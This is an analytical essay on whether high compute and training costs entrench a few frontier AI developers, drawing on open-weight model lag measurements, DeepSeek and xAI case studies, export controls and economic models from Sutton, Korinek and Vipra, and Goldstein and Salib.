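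Later entrants started with much more. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion before it had a product. At $2 an hour per GPU, that would be enough to rent about 114,000 H100s for a year, or 7% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, if none of it went to salaries. Its first model came out in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so it has had to rely on investors to pay for compute.

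### xAI's data centres and their tenant

xAI came closest to simply buying a place at the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023. The following year it installed 100,000 H100s in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, and doubled the number in another 92. It saved time by using an existing building and by running gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid.

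The resulting model, Grok 4, was soon surpassed. It scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, scored 147.3. Four weeks after Grok 4 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, but it labels these estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

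In February 2026, SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI with shares, valuing xAI at $250 billion. By May, xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI, and the contract has since grown. Colossus 1 had the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025.

That rent looks high. If Anthropic were getting only Colossus 1, it would be paying $5.71 an hour per H100-equivalent, compared with $2.35 for one-year H100 contracts in March. At $2.35, the same rent would cover about 730,000 H100-equivalents, more than both Colossus sites held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

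xAI didn't give up on the frontier. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and planned to expand that site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 holds many older chips, so xAI may have rented out the ones it could best spare. Still, a developer with more customers for its own models would have had less reason to hand half its compute to a rival.

One year's rent, at $15 billion, would return more than a third of the money xAI had raised, before running costs. Such income lowers the risk of financing a similar attempt, because a developer whose models fall behind can recover much of its hardware spending by renting out its chips while they are scarce, though it could not count on that in a glut.

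### Large budgets without a lead

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed that spring, so it restarted its AI effort. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work, and offered researchers very large pay packages. Mark Zuckerberg also promised them "industry-leading levels of compute".

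Meta's restart worked at first. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. But in November the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. That comparison does not include Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, but its models aren't clearly the best. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly above the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models in February 2026, but OpenAI overtook it two weeks later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 but behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Amazon plans to spend more than Google in 2026, but its model Ergo came out about six months behind.

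This is partly because these companies also use their chips to serve cloud customers and choose advertisements. But that doesn't explain Meta's position. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab had about as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. The two got very different results, so the quality of their research, data and engineering must have mattered a great deal.

### Cheaper ways to build a good model

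A developer that can't afford a frontier budget can get more from a smaller one in several ways. The most general is to use better algorithms, which need less compute for the same performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. It also reports that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

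Followers learn many of these improvements from published papers and from staff who change jobs, without paying for the experiments that failed. They also make improvements of their own. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, turns additional compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did a year earlier (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*). That is about the gain that would result if the compute needed for a given capability halved every nine months.

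Sparse designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, reduce computation by using only part of the model for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 sub-networks but uses only 16 of those sub-networks at a time. Thinking Machines' Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, according to *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026).

The saving doesn't extend to memory. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips to serve the model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla describes the model as open, but says most people who have it can't run it.

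A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation:

1. The follower collects a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with the reasoning where it can get it.
3. It throws out answers that software can show to be wrong.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

Training a model on a stronger model's answers is cheap because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error. In January 2025, DeepSeek compared this method with large-scale reinforcement learning, using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 47% of the problems in a school mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 73% when trained instead on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1.

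Leading developers forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation, but find it hard to prevent. Commentators disagree about how much Kimi K3 owes to it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, because they are far below its scores on popular benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks that Moonshot did train on Claude's outputs, but that this is far from the only reason for K3's abilities.

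Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with a way of checking the result. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the leading American developers pay very high prices for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. The argument over distillation tends to obscure this saving.

Finally, a follower can rent chips instead of building a data centre. It still needs enough of them for experiments, but MiniMax and Z.ai each disclosed research compute spending that was less than half of what OpenAI spent on final training runs alone in 2024.

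### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known example of cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the rest of the training took 5,000.

DeepSeek said that this sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. Because the sum was chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, it also left out salaries and the cost of acquiring data and serving users. The 5,000 hours could not have covered the development of the DeepSeek reasoning model whose outputs V3 learned from.

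DeepSeek's training cost also excludes the price of the chips. The company used 2,048 of them, which would cost about $80 million at $40,000 each, and it owned many more. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. If the final training run took between 10% and 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as it did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research programme used $24 million to $56 million of compute at the same rent of $2 per chip-hour.

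DeepSeek's V3 was still cheap to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, used 30.8 million chip-hours, which by the same method of counting cost $62 million, eleven times V3's cost. Almost all of the difference comes from sparsity. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

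V3 was also well behind the frontier. Among the open-weight releases that yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks, it had the largest lag, at 9.8 months. DeepSeek's R1, which followed a month later, drew much more attention. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, again excluding research.

### How large the gap is now

The measured gap depends on the test used and on when a follower counts as having caught up. Raschka uses a version of Artificial Analysis's index with scores that are comparable over time. Epoch AI averages the lag on its own index over nearly five months. Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

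The other two measurements cover hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, and Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model | 93 days |
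| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best available | 4.4 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 months |

A lag measured on one day depends on when models were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4. The lag then grew by a day every day and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

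Epoch AI's average avoids that problem, but its test for whether an open-weight model has caught up is generous to the open model. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model won in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

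The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since fallen. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and has since risen slightly. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up by the summer of 2027. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the two rates will probably converge because followers depend partly on what the leaders have already done.

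None of these figures isolates the effect of money. Moonshot has "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Interconnects, yet its lag is about half of Amazon's. The best open-weight models are a useful proxy for what a developer can do with less money, but a very rich company made one of them.

### Why benchmarks may understate the gap

Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those whose questions are private. Epoch AI gives such tuning as one reason its own estimate of the gap may be too low.

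Long tasks also reveal weaknesses that don't show up in short ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while on short hacking tasks it was only four months behind. AISI regards the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

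Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, and Axios treated its release as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink. But The Decoder reports that British testers found K3 far behind in hacking, so its general scores don't show that Amodei was wrong.

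A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leader is. Epoch AI found an average difference of 8 points on its index, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. thezvi, whose median guess for K3's lag was six months, adds that more happens in a month now than it used to. He also notes that K3 got its scores at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than its rivals.

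The gap between developers is probably larger than the gap between their released models, because leading developers hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. They can still use these models in their own research. Followers may also have unreleased models, but a developer that needs attention and customers has less reason to delay a release.

The gap may be slightly smaller than it looks. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July and planned to publish the parameters by July 27, so dating the model from the later day makes Moonshot look slightly slower. AISI also says it made little effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably lowered their results a little.

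### What export controls add

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, where developers are limited by US export controls as well as by money. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the government blocked the H800 too. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and put a lot of engineering into working around their slower connections.

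The rules have changed repeatedly since then, and the November 2026 ban on renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad removed another source of computing power. Smuggled B300 servers cost about 2.5 to 4 times as much in China as legal ones do in the United States. This premium is a barrier to entry by Stigler's definition, because the established American developers never had to pay it.

The export controls probably matter less for a single training run than they seem to. A sparse model can train on a few thousand chips, which a developer can get through old stock, smuggling or foreign data centres. Running experiments and serving customers takes far more chips. The controls should therefore slow Chinese developers mainly by limiting how many ideas they can test and how many users they can support, and the full effect may take years to show up in benchmark scores.

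The Chinese government offsets some of this through measures including an $8 billion fund that supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The fund equals about 1% of what the five American hyperscalers are expected to spend in 2026. Moonshot's lag would probably be shorter than 93 days without the controls, so that figure overstates how much a shortage of money alone would delay it.

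### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

If the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, it might seem that followers should eventually draw level. Pilz and colleagues explain why they may not. In their model, a developer's investment *i* buys an amount of compute that depends on hardware prices, and algorithms turn that compute into performance *p*:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. As both improve, reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed amount of money also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Followers benefit from the access effect while leaders benefit from the performance effect.

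Suppose that computation per dollar of hardware doubles every two years and that better algorithms halve the compute required every nine months, the rates Pilz and colleagues cite. A $200 million training run would then cost about $16 million two years later. A leader that still spent $200 million would get the equivalent of 12.7 times as much compute as before. If its spending had grown 3.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for training costs, it would get 156 times as much.

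The model also gives a rough idea of how long a follower's lag should be. If leader and follower raise their spending at the same rate, the lag in years is:

lag = ln(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain × yearly spending growth)

At the rates above, efficiency improves 3.56-fold a year. A follower that always spends a tenth as much as the leader stays about 11 months behind. If the follower's budget stops growing while the leader's keeps growing, the lag reaches 23 months after two years. So a poorer developer must keep raising more money to stop its lag from growing.

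By the same formula, a leader three months ahead would be spending less than twice as much as the follower. The real differences look much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The model scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above Grok 4, which was released less than seven months earlier, and used about 1% of Grok 4's training compute. At the assumed rate, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by only about 40% in that time.

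An older comparison fits the model much better. DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 by 7 points on the same index, 21 months later, with about a sixth of the compute. Better algorithms alone should have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 to about a fifth over that period. Grok 4's training may simply have wasted compute, but distillation and tuning to public benchmarks probably explain part of K2.5's result. Followers lose both advantages when they try to do something no leader has done before.

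Pilz and colleagues describe exceptions to their conclusion. The most important is a performance ceiling, beyond which improving a model doesn't make it more useful. A leader at the ceiling gains nothing from further efficiency, so followers catch up. If developers publish their models' parameters, others also get the performance without paying for the training. But large developers increasingly keep their algorithms secret, and some design their own chips, so followers don't receive all of the efficiency gains.

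On some tasks, models may already have little room left to improve. According to @IT, the research firm RedMonk treats the OpenAI and Anthropic models of November 2025 as a benchmark for "good enough" and thinks open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. But Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

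Customers' behaviour is consistent with both. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models, Chinese developers supplied 73% of the tokens in the latest week tracked by December 3, 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. But the Linux Foundation found that closed models received 96% of customers' spending on models there between May and September 2025. That figure is more than a year old, and OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most.

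## Whether these costs entrench a few developers

Customers who pay for closed models when free ones exist are paying for quality, which developers improve mainly through fixed spending on research and training. The economist John Sutton explained why a market like this can grow much larger without gaining more firms.

### Why a bigger market may not have more developers

Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* distinguishes two kinds of sunk cost. Technology determines exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, while firms choose endogenous ones, such as research or advertising, as a way of competing. A larger market has room for more firms when entry costs are exogenous, but when they are endogenous, firms in a larger market spend more, and the number of firms may not rise at all.

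Suppose, with invented figures, that customers spend $90 billion a year on AI. Each of *n* equally good developers gets 1/*n* of the sales and keeps 1/*n* of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, because more rivals mean thinner margins. Before development costs, each developer earns $10 billion a year if there are three of them and $5.6 billion if there are four. If a competitive model costs $8.9 billion a year to develop, the market can support three developers but not four.

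The table shows what happens if the market becomes ten times as large.

| Yearly sales | Yearly cost of a competitive model | Developers that can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $8.9 billion | 3 |
| $900 billion | $8.9 billion, as before | 10 |
| $900 billion | $89 billion, after rivals spend more on quality | 3 |

Developers spend more in the larger market because a slight improvement to a model earns ten times as much extra profit there. Each developer raises its spending until another improvement would cost more than it earned. The $89 billion figure is based on the assumptions that customers choose the model with the most quality per dollar and that a model twice as good costs eight times as much.

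The number of developers then depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises. If doubling quality multiplies the cost by 2^β, the number is the larger solution of this equation, rounded down:

*n* + 1/*n* − 2 = β/2

In the model, the limit on the number of developers doesn't depend on market size. If doubling quality multiplies cost by eight (β = 3), there is room for three developers. If it multiplies cost by a thousand (β ≈ 10), there is room for six, because outspending rivals is then a poor way to win customers.

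Evidence from other industries broadly supports Sutton. Symeonidis found that larger markets in British manufacturing were less concentrated, except in industries that spent heavily on research or advertising. Tougher price competition was also associated with higher concentration.

*Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, by contrast, found that among 31 chemical products, those with higher sunk costs relative to variable costs had more producers, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. Producers that can't recover their investment by leaving have a reason to stay. The result doesn't contradict Sutton, because chemicals are standard goods and producers don't win customers by outspending rivals on quality. Still, an AI developer tied to chips and long contracts might also keep competing after its models fall behind.

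### What Korinek and Vipra predicted

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They point out that one model can write software, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread its training costs over many industries. As those costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes it towards natural monopoly. Market growth has the opposite effect, and they find it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

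Sutton's theory is more definite. It predicts that spending and sales rise together while the number of leading firms stays small, and so far that looks right. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the whole market for generative AI was worth $3 billion in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion. In November 2024 the four top-ranked developers were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Although the market is now more than 40 times as large as it was in 2023, no fifth developer has stayed level with the best. Meta came close in April 2026. Two or three years is a short test, however, and a chip shortage may have kept some entrants out.

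Costs haven't clearly grown faster than revenue either. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, while its compute for research, training and internal use grew about fivefold. OpenAI's revenue is on course to rise about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its compute spending about threefold.

Korinek and Vipra also worried that the market might tip, as the markets for some internet platforms did. When a market tips, many firms compete at a loss for years, most give up, and the survivors raise prices. The platform markets tipped partly because of network effects, which make a product more useful to each person as others join. These effects are weak in AI, since nobody gains much from a stranger's use of ChatGPT. Data from users does help improve models, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main reason models get better.

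They identify a different feedback loop specific to AI. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, and its lead grows unless further progress becomes harder at a similar rate. Their evidence in November 2024 was that AI produced over a quarter of Google's new code. The loop is a more serious possibility now that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI agents. But several developers have held the lead since November 2024, and none has yet moved far ahead of the rest.

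### How much of a head start old chips give

A developer's accumulated chips are worth less as a barrier than their purchase price suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a stock triples in a year and nobody retires any chips, every 100 units at the start become 300 at the end, so 200 of the 300 are less than a year old. For a stock that grows by a factor of *g* each year:

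share under a year old = 1 − 1/*g*

A rival that started with nothing and matched one year of an incumbent's purchases would therefore have two-thirds of the incumbent's compute, which is what the incumbent had about four months earlier. If the rival matched two years of purchases, it would have eight-ninths.

If owners retire chips after *L* years, the new chips make up a larger part of what remains:

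share under a year old = (1 − 1/*g*) ÷ (1 − *g*^−*L*)

The last column of the table shows how long ago the incumbent's total compute equaled the amount it bought in the latest year, assuming it retires no hardware.

| Yearly growth of the stock | New share, nothing retired | New share, six-year life | New share, three-year life | Rival's lag after matching one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 75% | 75% | 76% | 2.5 months |
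| 3-fold | 67% | 67% | 69% | 4.4 months |
| 2-fold | 50% | 51% | 57% | 1 year |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 37% | 47% | 2.7 years |
| 1.2-fold | 17% | 25% | 40% | 9.8 years |

While compute is growing quickly, how long chips last hardly matters, because developers bought relatively few in earlier years. If growth slowed to 20% a year, chip life would matter a great deal. An incumbent would have bought 40% of its stock in the latest year if its chips lasted three years, but only 25% if they lasted six.

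Cheaper hardware helps the latecomer a little more. If compute triples yearly while performance per dollar improves by 49%, hardware spending doubles each year, so the latest year's chips account for half of the incumbent's total spending. By buying only those chips, a rival could get two-thirds of the incumbent's compute for half the money.

That half is still very large. At the estimated price of complete GB200 systems, matching the compute OpenAI added in 2025 would cost $38 billion to $60 billion. Quadrupling OpenAI's compute again in 2026 would take about 2.6 times as much new hardware by value. The main barrier is therefore the size of the yearly budget, more than the stock of chips bought in earlier years.

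Even a rival with enough money couldn't spend it all at once, because large sites take about two years to build and incumbents have already reserved much of the new capacity. If an incumbent keeps tripling its compute every year, a rival that takes two years to reach the incumbent's current level will have only about a ninth of the incumbent's compute by then, so it has to plan for the incumbent's future purchases.

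Buildings and power connections also last much longer than chips. As long as each new site is much larger than the last, incumbents have to keep paying for new buildings and power connections too. Once sites stop growing, an incumbent can refit an existing one-gigawatt site with new chips for about $24 billion, while a newcomer has to pay the full $38 billion. Compute can't keep growing at recent rates for many more years, so the buildings and power connections incumbents already own could become a stronger barrier by about the end of the decade.

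### The case that accounting favours incumbents

Kshirsagar and Chen reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*. They argue that AI chips last one to three years while companies depreciate them over five or six, and that the resulting overstatement of profits amounts to a "capital subsidy". In their account, the advantage passes along a chain:

1. Hyperscalers report higher profits, so they can raise money on better terms.
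2. They rent compute to partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic for less than it really costs.
3. The partners sell access to their models cheaply.
4. Businesses build those models into their work and find it hard to leave.
5. The hyperscalers sell the same businesses storage, databases and security.

By the time the true costs appear in the accounts, customers are committed and a better or cheaper rival can't win them over.

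To estimate the subsidy, Kshirsagar and Chen assume that the industry invests $300 billion a year, half of it in computing hardware. Depreciating one year's $150 billion of hardware over six years instead of three lowers the annual expense by $25 billion. They count this as a $75 billion subsidy over three years.

That calculation leaves out equal purchases in the later years, which would double the three-year total to $150 billion. The yearly gap would then shrink to zero by the sixth year, when the annual expense would be $150 billion under either method. After that, slower depreciation would raise a company's reported profit only if its purchases kept growing, as the hyperscalers' have.

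But an accounting gain brings in no cash, so it helps a company only if investors take reported profits at face value. Kshirsagar and Chen themselves cite Barclays analysts who had cut their earnings forecasts by up to 10% to allow for faster depreciation. Investors can also see what companies pay for chips in cash-flow statements, and in the autumn of 2026 they marked down shares of companies whose spending exceeded their cash from operations. A subsidy that depends on investors overlooking this spending has probably become small.

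The "revenue gap" in the title is even less reliable. Kshirsagar and Chen start from a forecast by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies will fall $800 billion short of the revenue they need in 2030. They raise that shortfall to over $1.5 trillion by dividing yearly capital costs by a required return of 15% to 20%. This would require each dollar of yearly capital cost to bring in five to seven dollars of revenue a year, but a dollar invested at those returns needs to earn only 15 to 20 cents of profit a year, besides recovering the dollar itself.

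### Three scenarios and the plateau that did not come

Writing in October 2025, Kshirsagar and Chen described three possible futures:

| Scenario | Do models keep improving with more compute? | Can customers switch easily? | Result for competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Less important | Developers with the most training capacity keep the lead |
| B | No | No | Early leaders keep their customers even against better rivals |
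| C | No | Yes | Overinvestment is wasteful, but newcomers can still compete |

They called A "increasingly implausible" because they thought progress was levelling off, and considered B the most likely.

Neither of their main premises has held up well. Customers were still renting six-year-old A100s in 2026, at higher prices than at the start of the year, so the estimate of a one-to-three-year useful life is too short for most chips. Capabilities also didn't level off. By October 2026, several models scored far above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

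If models are still improving, the worry about entrenchment shifts to scenario A, in which a developer without a huge training budget can't offer what customers want. Kshirsagar and Chen set this scenario aside, but it is closer to what happened. The fit is imperfect, because the developers with the most compute haven't always had the best models, and Meta's and xAI's results show that a large budget isn't enough by itself.

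### Whether customers are locked in

Lock-in could still matter while models improve. A business that changes developers may have to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests, retrain its staff and get new security approval. Kshirsagar and Chen compare this with internet search, where Google kept most users even though they could switch with one click. They argue that if such a small obstacle protected Google, months of engineering work should protect an AI developer far more.

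OpenAI's experience is evidence that an early lead in customers doesn't entrench a developer. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and that Microsoft, whose products used OpenAI's models, had another 30%. By October 2026 Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI, even after adjusting for differences in how the two count sales through cloud companies. Much of Anthropic's growth probably came from new uses, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's old customers left. But OpenAI's early lead didn't secure the customers who arrived later, and they account for most of the revenue in a market growing this fast.

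Search is also a poor comparison for business customers. Someone who types a query into a default search engine has little reason to compare it with another, but a company that spends millions on software agents can measure how many tasks each model completes and what they cost. Most of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use, whereas Kshirsagar and Chen described long contracts with penalties as the norm.

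Switching has also become technically easier. Kshirsagar and Chen acknowledge that many developers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and that tools such as LangChain let a business change models without rewriting its application. They still expect deep integration to outweigh these conveniences.

Businesses may be more firmly tied to their cloud company than to a model. Anthropic gets nearly half its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces, where a customer can often try another developer's model under the same security and billing arrangements. This makes it easier to switch from Anthropic to another developer, but doesn't make it easier to leave a cloud company such as Amazon. Customers' ties to a cloud company would hurt a new developer mainly if that company refused to list the developer's model or gave its own models better terms.

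The alliances cited in the lock-in argument have also loosened. Kshirsagar and Chen describe Microsoft and OpenAI as one coalition and Amazon and Anthropic as another. OpenAI has since added Google and Amazon as suppliers, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic now rents from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as Amazon. Developers evidently had enough bargaining power to avoid depending on one supplier.

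### What a crash would leave behind

American telecommunications companies built far too much network capacity in the late 1990s, although some of the apparent excess came from counting capacity that companies had swapped or leased from each other. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports that their capital expenditure rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed, but the fibre-optic cables they had laid became part of the later internet.

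Kshirsagar and Chen argue that the telecom crash helped competition because new companies could buy durable networks cheaply. In their view, an AI crash would be different. An entrant that bought abandoned H100s in 2027, for example, would have to compete with companies running much newer hardware.

Fast growth makes that example unrepresentative. If the stock of compute was still tripling every year when the crash came, two-thirds of it would be less than a year old. The crash would also cut orders for the next generation of chips, so the existing ones would stay close to the frontier for longer. Bankrupt owners would also leave buildings with power connections, where an entrant could install new chips. These sites are the closest equivalent to fibre, and they are valuable because they take years to build.

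If three-year-old chips were useless to a newcomer, they would be useless to an incumbent too, and the incumbent would have to buy a new fleet at the same time as its challengers. Kshirsagar and Chen reply that the incumbent's customers would wait for it to upgrade, so their argument about chips depends on their argument about lock-in.

A better reason to doubt that a crash would help entrants is who owns the chips. The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and most of them have other profitable businesses. They could keep their chips through a slump, use them for other work and buy the assets of neoclouds that failed. Telecom assets reached new owners because so many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt. Kshirsagar and Chen count 47 local telephone companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. A similar wave of bankruptcies in AI would probably affect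 CoreWeave and other indebted owners first, and leave most of the world's chips with their current owners.

### Rivalry among the few and entry by the many

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the idea that AI will end up with one dominant developer. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two could. If *C* is the cost of producing a quantity, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are what two separate firms would supply:

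*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

High fixed costs and low marginal costs can entrench a few firms, as they did with nineteenth-century railways. But Goldstein and Salib argue that fixed costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. They compare a possible $1 billion for training GPT-5 with about $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, several firms can afford training.

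Goldstein and Salib's figure for training is too low because it covers roughly one model's final run. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and training compute in 2025, which was half of its compute bill and around 60% of its revenue. The market still supports several developers, but fixed costs take up much more of it than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

Their main argument is that fast followers can erode a leader's position because training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate that the compute required halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that quickly, they argue, a competitor could have built a second line a few years later for a fraction of the price, and the first railway's monopoly would not have lasted.

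The railway analogy works for any fixed level of quality. A railway built last year still reaches the same town, but customers keep finding uses for new models that last year's models couldn't handle. A follower can stop a developer from overcharging for old abilities without ever competing on the newest ones.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, so a follower can be nearly as good for far less money. In the version of Sutton's model above, such steep costs would leave room for about six leading developers instead of three. That makes monopoly unlikely, though the frontier still wouldn't be open to everyone. Small differences in benchmark scores may also matter more to buyers than they appear to, if a slightly better model can finish a task that the other one can't.

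There is plenty of evidence that the leading developers compete. Within a few years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. The leaders were close even in 2024, when the top-ranked model would have beaten the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time in tests where people compared two anonymous answers, according to Korinek and Vipra.

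Price cuts don't make entry easier, though, since thinner margins support fewer firms. Four or five developers can compete vigorously for years without a sixth joining them. The last newcomer to reach the frontier was xAI, whose model ranked third 17 months after the company's founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, but xAI has since fallen behind.

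Differences between products could leave room for more developers. Goldstein and Salib argue that some people prefer Claude for its manner or for programming and others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, so many will pay for both, but they give no figures on how many do. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter make it easy for businesses to use several models, but those businesses may still buy only from the leading developers rather than from new ones.

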